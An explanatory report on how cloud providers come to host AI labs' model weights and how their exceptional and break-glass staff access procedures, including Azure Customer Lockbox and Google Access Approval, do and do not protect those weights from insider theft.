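# Emergency access and approval procedures for AI model weights hosted in the cloud

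## How a cloud provider comes to hold a lab's weights, and how exceptional access works

An AI model such as Claude or GPT consists of software and a very large set of numbers called weights. The company that develops the model, or lab, sets these numbers by training the model. During training, computers repeatedly make small changes to the weights, often for months, until the model performs well enough to sell. Few labs own enough computers to do this or to answer millions of users afterwards, so they use cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Copies of the weights are then held on machines that belong to another company.

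That other company, the host, has to keep the machines working. Automated tools do most of the repairs, but occasionally one of the host's staff has to get into a machine that staff normally cannot enter. Cloud providers have procedures for this exceptional access, which set who may ask for it, who has to agree, how long it lasts and what must be recorded. The providers developed these procedures for the documents and databases of ordinary business customers. They don't suit model weights well, partly because a single stolen copy does so much damage and partly because the lab that owns the weights is not always the host's customer.

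### What a single copy is worth

Weights are ordinary files. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one drive and can be copied over a ten-gigabit network connection in about 27 minutes. Anyone with the files, the software to run them and enough suitable chips can run the model. The software is some obstacle to an outsider, since labs tend to keep the designs of their best models private, but a host that runs a model also has the software.

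A lab cannot alter or recall stolen weights the way a company can change a leaked password or a bank can cancel a stolen card, and training a replacement model does nothing about the stolen copy. The originals stay in place, so the lab may not notice the theft for a long time. The thief can run the model beyond the reach of the lab's monitoring and account bans, and can remove its trained refusals with some further training. If an engineer snoops in a customer's mailbox, a log entry found a week later is still useful because the provider can warn the owner and dismiss the engineer, but a log entry found a week after weights are stolen mostly comes too late to contain the theft.

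Encryption only partly protects hosted weights. Hosts routinely encrypt stored files, which protects the weights if someone steals a drive. To run the model, however, chips have to multiply the user's input by the weights, and ordinary chips can do that only with unencrypted numbers. The serving software therefore obtains the key, decrypts the files and loads the weights into memory. According to AWS's documentation, when a customer uses its own key to encrypt a custom model on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, Bedrock creates a "grant" that allows the service to access and use that key. Withdrawing such a permission can stop the host from loading the model again, but it doesn't affect any copy that someone has already made.

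Computing directly on encrypted numbers would narrow this gap, but the known methods are far too slow for large models. Confidential computing is more practical. The hardware keeps memory encrypted and exposes the unencrypted data only inside a protected part of the processor. Labs cannot yet take this for granted. When Google began offering OpenAI's models to selected customers in October 2026, it listed such protections among the features it planned to add later, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026).

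### Three hosting arrangements

Labs have a strong commercial reason to place copies of their weights with multiple cloud providers. Anthropic, the lab behind Claude, earned 47% of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to a stock-market filing that Reuters reviewed and KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* cites. Hosting terms vary, and they determine whom the provider would ask for approval.

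In the simplest arrangement, the lab rents computers from the host and runs its own software on them, in its own account. The lab is then a customer of the host, like a bank or a retailer, and the weights are files in its account. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, with Amazon as its main cloud provider, as Banker.bg's *Anthropic разширява партньорството с Google и Broadcom за повече изчислителна мощност* (2026) reported from the company's April 2026 announcement. Google Cloud (2026) added that Anthropic would get several gigawatts of further TPU capacity from 2027, partly through Google Cloud services and partly as Google-built chips supplied through the chipmaker Broadcom. The chips supplied through Broadcom need not be in a Google data centre, so Google may host only part of that capacity.

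Neither announcement specifies which account holds which files. An AWS blog post, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, says model weights are typically stored in the research team's own AWS account, separate from the account of the team that deploys the model.

In a host-run service, by contrast, the lab delivers a copy of the model, and the host runs it in its own accounts and sells access to it. Bedrock is the best-documented case. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per lab in each region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and labs have no access to them. After a lab delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the lab's inference and training software into the accounts. This description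 doesn't mention weights, but a model cannot run without them, so they must be available to the same deployment.

For this copy of the weights, the lab is a supplier to Bedrock, whose customers are the businesses that send prompts to the model. AWS deliberately keeps the lab out of the deployment accounts and presents this as a benefit to those businesses, because it prevents the lab from reading their prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* describes the service as having "zero operator access", meaning that Anthropic's personnel have no access to the infrastructure. But Amazon generally uses the phrase for designs that keep out its own staff, so a lab that reads it as protection for its weights should check which company's staff it refers to.

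The cloud provider also has more than one copy to look after. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions from which customers can call Claude on Bedrock. Some may only forward requests elsewhere, but in seven (Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland, Stockholm, Tokyo and Melbourne) customers can have their requests handled entirely within the region, which implies that each holds a working copy of at least one Claude model.

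In a lab-run service, the lab operates the model and the cloud provider handles sale, billing or sign-in. When AWS (2026) launched Claude Platform on AWS in May, it said that Anthropic operates the service and processes customer data outside the AWS security boundary. That description is now partly out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store content for workspaces created since 18 September 2026, but older workspaces may still run elsewhere. Anthropic operates the service in both cases.

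The buyer of a lab-run service is the lab's customer for the model and the cloud provider's customer for billing and sign-in. The buyer can tell little from the invoice about where the weights are stored, because that depends on whose machines the lab uses. If the lab runs the service on its own machines, the cloud provider holds no weights. If it runs the service on the provider's machines, as Anthropic now does on AWS, the weights are presumably in the lab's own account, and the lab is again a customer renting machines.

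The offers on the three large clouds have changed considerably during 2026. By late October they stood as follows.

| Service | Who operates the model | Whose machines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Host-run |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS; possibly others for older workspaces | Lab-run |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google | Host-run |
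| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google | Lab-run |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Lab-run |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented | Lab-run |
| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Host-run |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud (preview) | Probably Google | Google | Probably host-run |
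| OpenAI models on Azure | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably host-run |

Google Cloud now sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says that the Anthropic-managed version also runs on Google Cloud, so Google's machines process Claude either way. Google decides when to retire each model in the version it manages, and its dates can differ from Anthropic's, as Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* notes. Google may therefore still run a model that Anthropic has stopped serving.

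Azure is the exception for Claude, because Anthropic operates both versions there. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the operator and as the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf, and Microsoft describes the arrangement the same way. Only seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, are available on Azure machines, according to the list in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The Fable and Mythos models, which include Anthropic's most capable, are not among the seven, so a customer who buys them through Foundry gets them from Anthropic's own infrastructure. AWS and Google both run Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in their host-run services, so Anthropic evidently does not object in principle to having its strongest models on other companies' machines. The difference on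 Azure may be due to contracts or timing.

Microsoft was the only large cloud provider offering OpenAI's models until the companies' exclusive distribution arrangement expired in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview on AWS on 28 April. By July, according to Amazon, the GPT-5.6 models were generally available and ran on Bedrock's own inference engine, which makes them a host-run service like Claude in Bedrock. It is less clear who operates the models in Google's October preview. Help Net Security reported that Google Cloud processes the requests, and the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, according to StartupCafe's *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026). Both facts suggest that Google operates them. But customers buy access through Google's marketplace, which is also how Anthropic sells the version of Claude that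 it runs itself.

The evidence for Azure is indirect. Microsoft says that it hosts and manages the models it sells as a "serverless" service, where the buyer never handles a machine, and that it acts as data processor. The statement is about the catalogue in general, not OpenAI's models in particular, though by far the most likely arrangement is that Microsoft runs those too.

The hosting arrangement affects approval because two of the hosts let customers approve or refuse some requests for access, Microsoft through Customer Lockbox and Google through Access Approval. When a lab rents the machines, the customer is the lab, but in a service run by the host, the customer is a business that uses the model and has no stake in keeping the weights secret.

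### A request for access, step by step

The details differ between companies, but well-run hosts handle exceptional access in roughly the same way. Suppose a machine serving a lab's model keeps crashing and the automated tools cannot find out why.

Exceptional access begins with a ticket, a numbered record of the fault, which ties the access to an existing problem. A ticket from the monitoring system or a customer's complaint is better evidence than one the engineer wrote, since a dishonest engineer can invent a fault. The engineer then writes a justification that names the machine and the rights required and explains why ordinary tools are not enough. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a Google handbook by Heather Adkins, Betsy Beyer, Paul Blankinship and colleagues, describes this practice. It favours structured justifications, such as a case number, because software can check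 that the case exists and is still open. Free text such as "debugging" gives little information.

The engineer has no administrative rights on the machine until this point, when the system grants them for this one task. Engineers call this just-in-time access. Its main benefit is that someone who steals the engineer's password when no grant is active gets an account that can't open anything sensitive.

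Before the rights take effect, a second person has to agree. Adkins and colleagues call this multi-party authorization, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. A second person catches honest mistakes and forces a dishonest engineer to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague, which may not be hard. Adkins and colleagues warn that approvers need enough context to judge a request, and that people find it hard to refuse a manager or senior engineer, particularly one standing next to them. They suggest providing a way to refer doubtful approvals to a security team afterwards. NIST is more concerned with accomplices and recommends rotating the approvers.

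It is hard to tell from the standards how common dual authorization is among hosts. NIST includes it in its catalogue of controls but in none of its three baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation can therefore meet even the high baseline without requiring a second person to approve privileged commands. A certificate based on that baseline doesn't guarantee a second approver, so a lab that wants one should look for it in the contract.

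If the host offers customer approval, it happens at this stage, in addition to the internal approval. The access rights then last for a fixed period and expire automatically. Hosts measure these periods in hours, which is reasonable for diagnosing a crash but long enough to copy weights. A four-hour window is nearly nine times the 27 minutes needed to send the two-terabyte model in the earlier example over an ordinary data-centre link, so the time limit protects the weights only if something else, such as a cap on outgoing traffic, slows the copying.

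While the engineer works, the system logs the session. A good log records the commands as well as the login, and the engineer must not be able to edit it. A separate NIST control requires two people to delete or move audit records. Afterwards, a reviewer compares the log with the ticket. Busy teams skip this step most easily, but without it the log is useful only for reconstructing a theft that somebody has noticed by other means.

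### Break-glass access

The ordinary procedure requires a working approval system and an available approver, and a host may have neither during a serious outage. Hosts therefore keep an emergency route, which engineers call break-glass access, after the glass broken to reach a fire alarm. It skips the second person's approval and, where the host normally asks for it, the customer's consent. The strongest form, which Adkins and colleagues describe, bypasses the authorization system altogether, because that system may be what has failed.

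Break-glass access bypasses the normal checks, so other controls have to compensate. Adkins and colleagues recommend that a host restrict this access to a small group, generally the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use closely and have the teams test the mechanism regularly. For emergency access to Google's internal network, they also restrict use to specific locations with extra physical access controls. NIST accepts that staff may activate an emergency account without the normal authorization, but its moderate and high baselines require the system to disable or remove the account automatically after a set time. NIST also describes an "audited override", in which named roles may override the access controls under defined conditions and the system logs the override.

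An emergency login should set off an alarm immediately, expire automatically and lead to a mandatory review. The alarm should go to people outside the engineer's own team, who have no incentive to explain the login away. If the normal route is slow, staff will start using the emergency one for routine work, and people will stop responding to an alarm that goes off every day.

Even a well-designed emergency access route relies on detecting misuse rather than preventing it. That makes sense for most customer data, because a long outage would harm the customer more than a brief, recorded intrusion. It is less suitable for model weights, which may already have been stolen by the time someone responds to an alert. The risk depends largely on whether emergency access includes reading the model's files or only restarting the machines that serve it.

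### Four routes to the weights

A person inside the host who wants a lab's weights has broadly four ways to reach them: an approved login, an emergency login, a change to the software that the host deploys, and physical access to the machines. Approval procedures mainly affect the approved login. An approver can refuse a request or limit it to one machine, and any access granted is time-limited and logged. But these controls cannot establish what the engineer intends, and an engineer with a real fault to repair has a valid reason to be on the machine, whatever else they intend.

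An emergency login is designed to skip approval, but it still triggers an alarm and a review. AWS's zero operator access is instead meant to give operators no way to log in, so there is no login to approve.

Changes to deployed software are harder to control through access requests because they can be made without logging in to the machine that holds the weights. The serving software already works with the decrypted weights, so somebody who can alter it, or the layers underneath it, may be able to get at the weights without filing a request. The defences are code review, signatures on approved versions and control over who may release them. These are separate from login controls, and a host may be strict about one and lax about the other. Adkins and colleagues treat mandatory code review as a form of multi-party authorization, and NIST has a counterpart to dual authorization that covers system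 changes.

In a host-run service, the host deploys the serving software. On rented machines, including those used for a lab-run service, the lab deploys it, which removes one opportunity for the host to access the weights. The host still maintains the firmware and usually the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.

Some staff still need physical access to the machines, because somebody has to replace failed drives and chips. Encryption in storage helps most here, since a stolen drive is useless without the key. It does less to protect a running machine, which holds the unencrypted weights in memory. To protect running machines, the host relies on guards, cameras, locked racks and rules about who may work alone. A technician who opens a rack does not normally go through the system that approves logins.

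## Azure Customer Lockbox: the customer approves Microsoft's access

Customer Lockbox requires the customer's consent in addition to the ordinary approved login. When a Microsoft engineer requests access to customer data on Azure, Lockbox holds the request until someone at the customer approves it. Microsoft already asked for consent before Lockbox, as it said when announcing the preview, but the support team did so while handling a ticket. Lockbox moved the decision to the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their accounts, and made access depend on the customer's approval. The preview covered only virtual machines, but by June 2025 the list of supported services had 42 entries.

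### From support ticket to expiry

Suppose the crashing server from the earlier example is a virtual machine in the lab's own Azure account, which makes the lab Microsoft's customer. The lab's staff cannot fix the fault, so they open a support ticket. An Azure support engineer first tries standard tools and "service generated data", the logs and measurements that Azure produces. Microsoft says that most support work needs no access to customer data, so most tickets should be resolved at this stage.

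If these tools fail, the engineer applies to Microsoft's just-in-time access service for higher permissions. A different engineer may apply if support has passed the problem to the Azure DevOps team. The service checks which resource the request covers, what level of permission it involves, and whether the engineer has signed in with multifactor authentication or an "isolated identity", presumably an account separate from the one the engineer uses for email. Some of the service's rules also require approval from someone at Microsoft, such as the customer support lead or the DevOps manager. Microsoft says only that a request "might" include this approval, so a lab cannot assume that a second Microsoft employee has reviewed the request.

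Lockbox applies only after these checks, and only if the request requires direct access to customer data. In July 2024, Microsoft gave the example of a remote desktop session on a customer's virtual machine. Microsoft's systems determine which requests require such access, and Microsoft does not notify the customer about the others.

The request now enters the "Customer Notified" state, and the engineer waits. Who can approve it depends on how much it covers. An Azure subscription is a container for machines, databases and other resources that a customer manages and pays for together. The subscription's Owners can approve access to its resources, as can anyone with the narrower role of Azure Customer Lockbox Approver for Subscription. Only Global Administrators, who hold the most powerful role a customer can assign, can approve access to the tenant, which is the customer's whole directory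 of users and accounts.

The approvers receive an email with a link to the portal, where one of them approves or denies the request. Microsoft describes no option to require two approvals, so a lab that requires two for its own staff's access to weights would have to arrange the second approval outside Lockbox. The approver can see how long the access would last and can open the original support ticket. The ticket is probably the most useful evidence, because if a colleague opened it, the approver can ask them whether the fault is real. Lockbox also handles requests about problems that Microsoft found itself, and the approver may then have little evidence except Microsoft's description.

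An unanswered request expires after four days, and the engineer gets no access. A denial ends the request immediately. Approval gives the engineer access for the period stated in the request, which the approver apparently cannot shorten. Microsoft's Azure documentation gives no maximum length for this period.

Azure then logs what happened to the request. Events for subscription requests appear in the Azure activity log under names such as "Create Lockbox Request", "Approve Lockbox Request" and "Lockbox Request Expiry". Events for tenant-wide requests go into a separate audit log in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft removed the History tab from the Lockbox page, citing technical limitations, so a customer who wants the full history has to search both logs.

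The Lockbox events that Microsoft lists cover the request and the decision, but not what the engineer did after logging in. Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, an analyst's guide for Microsoft's customers, therefore overstates what Lockbox does by crediting it with ensuring a complete audit trail for access. The customer needs another source for the engineer's actions. In the preview announcement, Microsoft suggested the monitoring agent that some customers install on their virtual machines. Such an agent can record activity inside the virtual machine, but not on the physical server underneath, where an engineer could also do the work.

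Microsoft 365 has its own version of Customer Lockbox, which is stricter in several respects. It requires a second Microsoft employee to act on every request for customer content. Approved engineers use a set of pre-approved commands, and the customer's audit log records their actions under the name "Microsoft Operator", with the time, network address and type of activity.

| | Lockbox for Azure | Lockbox for Microsoft 365 |
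|---|---|---|
| Time the customer has to answer | Four days | 12 hours |
| Longest access | The period stated in the request | Four hours |
| Second approver inside Microsoft | Under some rules | Always |
| What the customer's log contains | The request and the decision | The request, the decision and the engineer's actions |
| Cost | Free with a support plan | Included in the top licences, an add-on for others |

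The difference probably comes from the products. A mail service needs only a limited set of repairs, and Microsoft can write a command for each. An Azure virtual machine can run anything, so an engineer debugging one may need much freer access. Still, Microsoft has evidently built a system that limits access to four hours and shows customers what its engineers did. A lab with enough bargaining power could reasonably ask for the same on the machines that hold its weights.

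### Turning Lockbox on

Customers have to opt in to Lockbox. A Global Administrator enables it for the whole tenant and, as Miller notes, cannot enable it for a single subscription. The feature is free, but the customer needs an Azure support plan of at least the Developer level or Microsoft's Unified Support. Miller points out that this could exclude companies that buy Azure support from a third party. These conditions should not be a problem for a large lab.

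Lockbox works only for the services on Microsoft's list. In June 2025 the list included virtual machines, storage, Azure Kubernetes Service (which manages clusters of machines) and the registry for software containers, so it covered the main things a lab would rent to run its own model. It did not include Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and deploying models, or Key Vault, which stores customers' encryption keys. Microsoft may have left out Key Vault because its engineers have no ordinary way to read the keys. One entry reads only "OpenAI", so it is unclear whether it refers to the model's weights or only to what customers send to the model. Support for Data Box, a device for moving large amounts of data into and out of Azure, is still labeled a preview in Microsoft's *Use Customer Lockbox for Azure Data Box (Preview)*.

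A customer can also meet all the conditions and still have nobody able to approve a request. This happens because many careful companies give their own administrators just-in-time access through Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM), in which an employee is "eligible" for a powerful role and activates it for a limited time when needed. Lockbox, however, determines who may approve when it starts processing a request, and it does not recognise roles activated or assigned later.

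A lab might have four engineers who are eligible to be Owners of the subscription, but none with the role active when Microsoft's request arrives at 3 a.m. If the on-call engineer activates the role five minutes later, they still cannot approve the request. Microsoft tells customers to activate the role before the request is initiated, but customers often do not know when that will be. Roles assigned at the management group level, above the subscription, also do not let their holders approve requests.

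A lab would avoid the problem by permanently assigning the narrower approver role on each subscription. The people who hold that role could answer requests at any hour without also having an Owner's power over the lab's machines. If a lab gets this wrong, Microsoft's engineer stays locked out and the fault goes unrepaired. That outcome protects the secrecy of the weights, but it also gives both companies a reason to use the emergency route the next time a model is down.

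### When Microsoft does not ask

Even with Lockbox enabled, Microsoft excludes three kinds of access from it.

Emergencies are the broadest exception to Customer Lockbox. In the July 2024 documentation, Microsoft defined them as situations outside standard operating procedures that require urgent action, either to restore access to online services or to prevent the corruption or loss of customer data. By June 2025 Microsoft had added another purpose, "to investigate a security or abuse incident". The earlier text mentioned security incidents only as an example of something that might require Microsoft to recover or restore a service, whereas under the later wording an investigation is sufficient by itself.

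It is unclear exactly when the wording changed between those two versions, or whether the longer wording is still in force. Miller's account of April 2026 mentions only urgent action to restore access or prevent loss of data. But it condenses the exclusion into a single line, so leaving out the added wording is weak evidence that Microsoft has withdrawn it. A lab that relies on Lockbox should check the current text.

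The added words matter more for weights than they might for a company's mailboxes. Restoring a service often takes only a restart, and the reason for access disappears once the service works again. An investigation has no such natural end, and it usually involves reading files, logs and sometimes the contents of memory. Microsoft's documentation does not define "security or abuse incident". Microsoft has good reason not to ask permission when the customer is the suspect, because a Lockbox request would warn a criminal who had rented the machines, but the exclusion also covers customers who aren't suspects. If somebody appears to have stolen a lab's weights from Azure, Microsoft's staff could examine the machines that hold them without the lab's approval, even though one of those staff might be the thief.

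Microsoft decides what counts as an emergency. It says these "break glass" events are rare and that its staff can resolve most of them without access to customer data.

The next exclusion is inadvertent exposure, in which an engineer working on the Azure platform happens to see customer data. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that captures traffic while tracing a fault and finds customer data in it. According to Microsoft, such captures rarely expose meaningful amounts of it. That is plausible for network traffic, but a copy of a server's memory, which engineers sometimes take after a crash, could contain a large part of a model. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether it would treat such a copy as inadvertent exposure or ask the customer first. Microsoft recommends customer-managed keys as an additional safeguard, but these do not protect weights already loaded into memory.

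External legal demands for data do not trigger a Lockbox request, so the lab's approver cannot use Lockbox to refuse a court order or a warrant, though the lab may have other legal options.

### What remains when Lockbox is bypassed

When there is no Lockbox request, the customer depends on Microsoft's internal controls. Microsoft does not specify which steps of the just-in-time procedure still apply in an emergency. It says that its controls on access to customer data in core online services "align with NIST 800-53" and that SOC 2 audits validate them, but alignment with NIST 800-53 does not guarantee a second approver.

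A SOC 2 audit is an independent examination of a service company's controls. The auditor checks whether the company has the controls it describes and, in the more thorough version, tests whether they worked over a period of months. The audit is useful because it can reveal problems a customer could not discover alone, such as engineers regularly skipping the review after an emergency login. But auditors generally test samples, and their report comes out after the period it covers. A lab cannot learn from it whether anybody opened the lab's machines on a particular night, and if the emergency login that touched its weights was not in the sample, the audit provides no direct evidence about that login.

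When Microsoft's access falls under one of the exclusions, there is no Lockbox request, so the customer gets no email and the activity log contains no Lockbox entry. A customer who finds no entry therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft stayed out or used an exclusion. The customer's monitoring agent might have recorded an engineer who logged in to the virtual machine itself, but it would not have recorded one who worked on the server underneath.

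Microsoft promises to notify customers of a breach of their data. *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* sets the limit at 72 hours from the declaration of an incident, and Microsoft says that the notice describes the nature of the breach, its approximate impact on users and any steps to limit the damage. The promise applies only if Microsoft concludes that there was a breach, and an emergency login that Microsoft authorised is not one, even if the engineer read customer data. The declaration could also come long after the event. If somebody can copy the weights in half an hour, such a notice would mainly help the lab prepare for the consequences.

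A lab could ask Microsoft to notify it after each emergency login to a machine that holds its weights. The notice would give the reason for the login, its duration and a list of the commands used. Microsoft would not have to delay any repair to provide it.

### How often it happens

Microsoft does not appear to publish how many Lockbox requests it makes, how many customers refuse, or how often its staff use the emergency route. It appears to say only that emergency use is "rare". Microsoft does regularly publish information about law enforcement requests for data, so it has some experience with this kind of reporting. Counts of emergency accesses would let a lab judge whether the emergency exclusion is used exceptionally or routinely. A lab with Lockbox enabled can at least count its own requests from the logs.

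The next best evidence would be the number of Microsoft staff with permanent administrative rights, since a just-in-time system restricts only people without them. Microsoft says that no staff have ongoing permission to access customer content in Microsoft 365, but it makes no equally clear statement in the Lockbox documentation for Azure.

In its November 2025 progress report on the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, Microsoft said that it had reduced standing administrative access to its source code and engineering systems and now required just-in-time elevation. It did not say how many people had held standing access or how many still did. An earlier report, quoted by Practical 365, a website for Microsoft administrators, also gave no figure, saying that Microsoft had "significantly reduced" the number of people in admin roles in its engineering system.

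The figures Microsoft publishes cover other measures. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in covered 99.6% of employees and devices. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the summary of the July 2026 report, puts coverage at 99.97% of pairs of users and devices. This sign-in makes it much harder for an outsider to impersonate an engineer, but it does not limit what the engineer can do. By November 2025 Microsoft also required locked-down computers for all access to its production systems, which limits what software an engineer can install and what data they can take. The overview page, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives at their target, three close to completion and twelve with significant progress, but it also gives no figure for standing access.

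Microsoft's "high-privilege reduction program", which the company described as 78% complete in November 2025, concerns access by software, not the staff access that Customer Lockbox covers. Kannan (2025), a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, explains the problem in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*. One application may be able to read customer content stored by another without showing that it is acting for a particular user. Anyone who takes over the first application, or steals its credentials, can then pose as any user of the second. More than 200 engineers worked to remove such arrangements from Microsoft 365, and they had dealt with over 1,000 by July 2025.

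Lockbox would not have caught misuse of those arrangements, because it responds when an engineer requests access, and an application that already has permission does not request it. Kannan's figures are for Microsoft 365, and Microsoft gives no comparable count for the Azure services a lab would use to store or run a model.

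## Google Access Approval and the controls around it

Azure's Lockbox shows customers that a Microsoft engineer asked for access, but not what the engineer then did. Google built its controls in the opposite order, starting with Access Transparency, a log of what its staff do. Later the same year, Valente's *Introducing Access Approval and new Access Transparency services* announced Access Approval, which makes Google's staff wait until the customer agrees. Google then added Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason to each use of a customer's encryption key and lets the customer refuse.

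Google's customer holds these controls, so they are most useful to a lab that rents machines in its own Google Cloud account. The services that support Access Approval include virtual machines, storage and, since September 2025, Google's TPU chips. The list also includes Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, but it is unclear from the list whether this covers another company's weights.

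### A log of what Google's staff do

When Access Transparency is on, each time Google's staff access content that the customer has uploaded to a supported service, an entry appears in the customer's own logs in near real time. Google's auditors also monitor these accesses, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls*. The entry shows what the employee did and why, which resource was affected, and where the employee's office is. Since March 2021 it has also listed the approval that allowed the access, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, so a lab can compare what it approved with what the employee did.

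Log entries appear in near real time, but still after the access they record, so the log can help contain a theft of weights only if software reads each entry and alerts somebody at once.

Google employees' access depends on their role. Google Cloud (2020), in a whitepaper on privileged access, described four groups: customer service representatives, who answer calls and emails; technical support engineers, who take the harder cases; software engineers, who build the services; and site reliability engineers, who keep them running. Google wrote that customers' own requests for help accounted for the overwhelming majority of staff access, and that support staff see only data of low sensitivity, such as the name of a storage bucket (a container for files). If support staff's access is that limited, a dishonest employee would have a better chance of reaching model weights from an engineering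 team than from the support desk.

Google Cloud (2025) gives the same reasons for access as the whitepaper. Staff may need customer data to handle a support request, recover from an outage, answer a legal request or carry out a review that Google initiates for security, fraud, abuse or compliance reasons. Google calls these reviews rare. In its example, an automated detector finds a customer's virtual machine mining bitcoin, and Google confirms that malware is responsible and removes it.

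Google is less clear about whether a second employee must agree. One of its principles is that staff "can't access customer data without another individual approving the request", but further down the same page Google says a colleague's authorisation is needed only "if required by the tools". In a separate description of its principles, Google Cloud calls access by one person alone "extremely difficult", which does not rule it out. A lab should base its plans on the weakest of these statements unless its contract guarantees a second approver.

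### From request to revocation

Suppose the crashing virtual machine from the earlier example runs on Google Cloud, and a Google engineer needs to log in. The engineer has to be on the access list for that resource, use a trusted device, sign in with a hardware security key and enter a justification, such as a ticket number, in Google's internal tools. If the lab uses Access Approval, the engineer then has to wait for the lab to approve the request.

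According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the lab receives the request by email or through Pub/Sub, a service that passes messages between programs. It can answer in the web console or through an API, which lets software respond. The lab can assign the approver role to a person, a group or a service account, which is an identity for software. A program could check at any hour whether the lab had opened the ticket that the request cites. A lab would probably still want a person to decide on any request for access to weights.

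The request states the resource, the reason and when access would end. It also gives the country where the engineer has a permanent desk and the country where the engineer must be during the access. In the sample request in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*, an engineer in the United States cites a support case and asks for five days of access to an entire project, Google's container for a customer's related resources. Approval covers everything inside the resource, so a lab that approves access to a bucket approves access to every file in it, including any weights.

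The approver can choose when the access ends, an option that Lockbox for Azure apparently lacks. Google Cloud's *AccessApprovalSettings*, a reference page for developers, recommends a default of 30 days. In that time, an engineer could copy the two-terabyte model about 1,600 times over the network link in the earlier example, so a lab should set a much shorter limit.

Other settings restrict what Google's staff may ask for. A lab can tell Google that it prefers requests for single resources over requests for whole projects, but Google promises only to ask its staff to comply "when possible". A stricter setting limits Google to requests with a case number that the lab can look up. The lab can then check whether the case exists and what it is about, which makes it harder for a dishonest engineer to invent an internal fault.

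A customer can also turn on Access Approval without approving anything. Google offers three modes:

| Mode | Access for a support case the customer opened | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| Approval Required (the default) | Waits for the customer | Waits for the customer |
| Streamlined Support | Approved instantly | Waits for the customer |
| Transparency | Approved instantly | Approved instantly |

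The security company Trend Micro publishes a compliance check that counts Access Approval as enabled if a project inherits it from a higher level. The project in its example is in Transparency mode, in which Google's staff never wait for approval. If an audit reports that Access Approval is on, a lab should therefore ask which mode applies.

If nobody answers the request, it expires after 14 days and the engineer gets no access, according to a 2024 version of Google Cloud's reference documentation. The lab bears the consequences of the delay, since Google's service guarantees do not apply to disruption that Access Approval prolongs. Google told customers not to enable Access Approval on projects that need high availability and fast support, but by September 2025 it had softened this to advising caution.

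When Google launched the feature, Doug Cahill, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *GCP addition targets cloud data access, privacy fears*, suggested almost the reverse, that customers could reserve the strictest controls for their most critical applications. A lab has reason to follow both pieces of advice but cannot, because the machines that answer its users' requests need high availability and also hold the weights.

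The lab can revoke an approval at any time, and has been able to do so in the console since November 2022. Google says its staff cannot use a closed justification or one for a case they are not working on.

### Who holds the signing key

Since a preview in December 2021, Google has attached a digital signature to approvals. Software signs the approval record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record since. The signature doesn't prove that a sensible person made the decision or that the engineer kept to it.

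By default, Google holds the private key. The signature then protects the record against accidental damage and against an employee who can edit it but cannot use the key. It gives the lab little protection against Google as a company, because Google could sign a false approval.

The lab can instead supply its own key, either through Google's key management service or from a system outside Google. It must then give Access Approval's service account permission to sign with that key, according to Google Cloud's *(Optional) Configure Access Approval with a custom signing key*. Google's software therefore still requests the signature, even when the lab holds the key.

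With an outside key, Google can no longer produce a valid signature by itself, which is why Google Cloud's *Strengthening our European data sovereignty offerings with Assured Workloads for EU* presents the arrangement as evidence that an outside party approved the access. The lab's key system can also keep its own record of each signature, and Google's staff cannot edit that record. But the lab needs a rule for when to sign, because if its system signs whatever Google's software sends, the lab has a better record but no real power to refuse.

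Some customers have another company check the records. T-Systems, a German company that offers extra controls on Google Cloud, helps them set up signed approvals. It also asks for permission to see their Access Approval history and Google's support case numbers, to check whether each access by Google's staff matches an approval. A lab could give this job to its own security team, as long as the people checking the records don't also approve the requests.

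### Key Access Justifications

Google normally encrypts stored files with keys that it controls. With external key management, the customer keeps the key in another company's system, outside Google's infrastructure. When Google's software has to decrypt a file, it sends a request to that system.

Key Access Justifications adds a reason to each request for the key. The customer writes a policy that allows some reasons and refuses others, and the system applies it automatically. A lab could release the key to its own serving software to load the weights, but refuse it to Google staff repairing an outage.

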